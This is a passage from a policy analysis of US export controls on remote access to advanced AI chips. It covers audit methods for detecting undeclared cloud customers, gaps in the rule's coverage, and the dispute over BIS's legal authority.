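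### Auditing rented capacity

An auditor could compare the number of chips in a data centre with the number it has allocated to each use:

unexplained = installed − rented − used by the provider − idle or under repair

If the Japanese provider has 5,000 chips and its records show 3,600 rented, 900 in its own use and 300 idle or under repair, then 200 are unexplained. A provider with a secret customer would probably list that customer's chips as idle or in its own use rather than leave them unexplained. The auditor could check whether chips are idle from power readings, because busy chips draw several times as much power. Checking the provider's own use is harder, because the auditor would have to identify the project and the staff running it.

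An auditor could help detect undeclared customers by picking chips and times at random and having the provider show which account was using each chip. If an undeclared customer were using 200 of the provider's 5,000 chips, or 4%, the auditor would need about 57 checks for a 90% chance of checking at least one of that customer's chips.

But in the hidden-owner case, every chip belongs to a declared account, so the provider would pass this audit. The auditor would also have to check whether the customers are plausible. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, 500 H100s cost about $11 million a year. A company with three employees and no products should be able to explain why it needs the chips and where the money comes from.

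Customers have good reasons to object to audits. A list of accounts can reveal that a drug company has started a large project, and a record of jobs can reveal much more. But to find out who uses the chips, an auditor mostly needs to know who owns the customer, what payments it has made, how many chips it uses and for how many hours. The provider already has this information for billing, so it does not have to open the customer's data or code. Independent auditors could examine these records and send BIS only the cases they cannot resolve.

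Checking the recommender exemption would be more intrusive, because an auditor would have to establish what the chips were calculating. The same applies to an Irish company suspected of training a model for a Chinese client. Contracts and payments may show that the client exists, but they are weak evidence of which jobs the company ran for it and on which chips. Foreign privacy laws may also limit what a provider can give the US government.

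### Providers with little to lose

BIS has the most influence over providers that want to keep buying American chips. A company that expects to replace its servers in two years will probably answer its supplier's questions, but one set up to buy a single batch and rent it to one Chinese customer can ignore them once the chips have arrived.

Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The department could respond with import restrictions or add companies to its Entity List, which would make it hard for them to get American technology. These threats could persuade a government with a large data-centre industry to demand customer records on BIS's behalf. They would have less effect on providers using Chinese-made chips that are outside US jurisdiction.

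Data centres in the United States are also outside the new control, because chips installed there have never left the country. The National Law Review points out that the rule therefore does not cover a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Texas, for example. The customer-identity proposal of January 2024 would have applied to the American provider in this case. This is an odd gap in a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, because BIS can reach providers in the United States much more easily than those in Malaysia.

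### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The law behind the regulations, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises BIS to control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, but does not clearly extend to services performed with those items.

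BIS also supported a bill that would give it this power. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, would extend export controls to remote access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule without the act. Agencies also seem to have disagreed about the rule. As a sign of this, WilmerHale points to BIS's (2026) announcement that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

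BIS has its strongest case when a supplier ships new chips, because the shipment is an export or re-export and BIS has long attached end-use conditions to both. The duty to collect customer records before shipping is therefore probably secure. BIS's case is more doubtful when the provider later changes customers, because the provider is supplying a service with chips it already has. BIS can answer that its regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. Critics can reply that the provider is still the chip's user and that its customer only receives the results.

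The 90-day deadline is harder to justify. If a data centre serves the same Chinese customer on the same chips before and after 19 November 2026, nobody has exported anything and the use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the new licence would lift. BIS could still refuse licences for a provider's next chips, so many providers may comply rather than challenge the deadline in court.

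Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable". A company that relied on the agency's published advice in 2024 could argue that it had no fair warning of the 50% test. BIS's claims may also make its investigations harder, because providers that fear punishment for old contracts have less reason to hand over their customer records.

Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.
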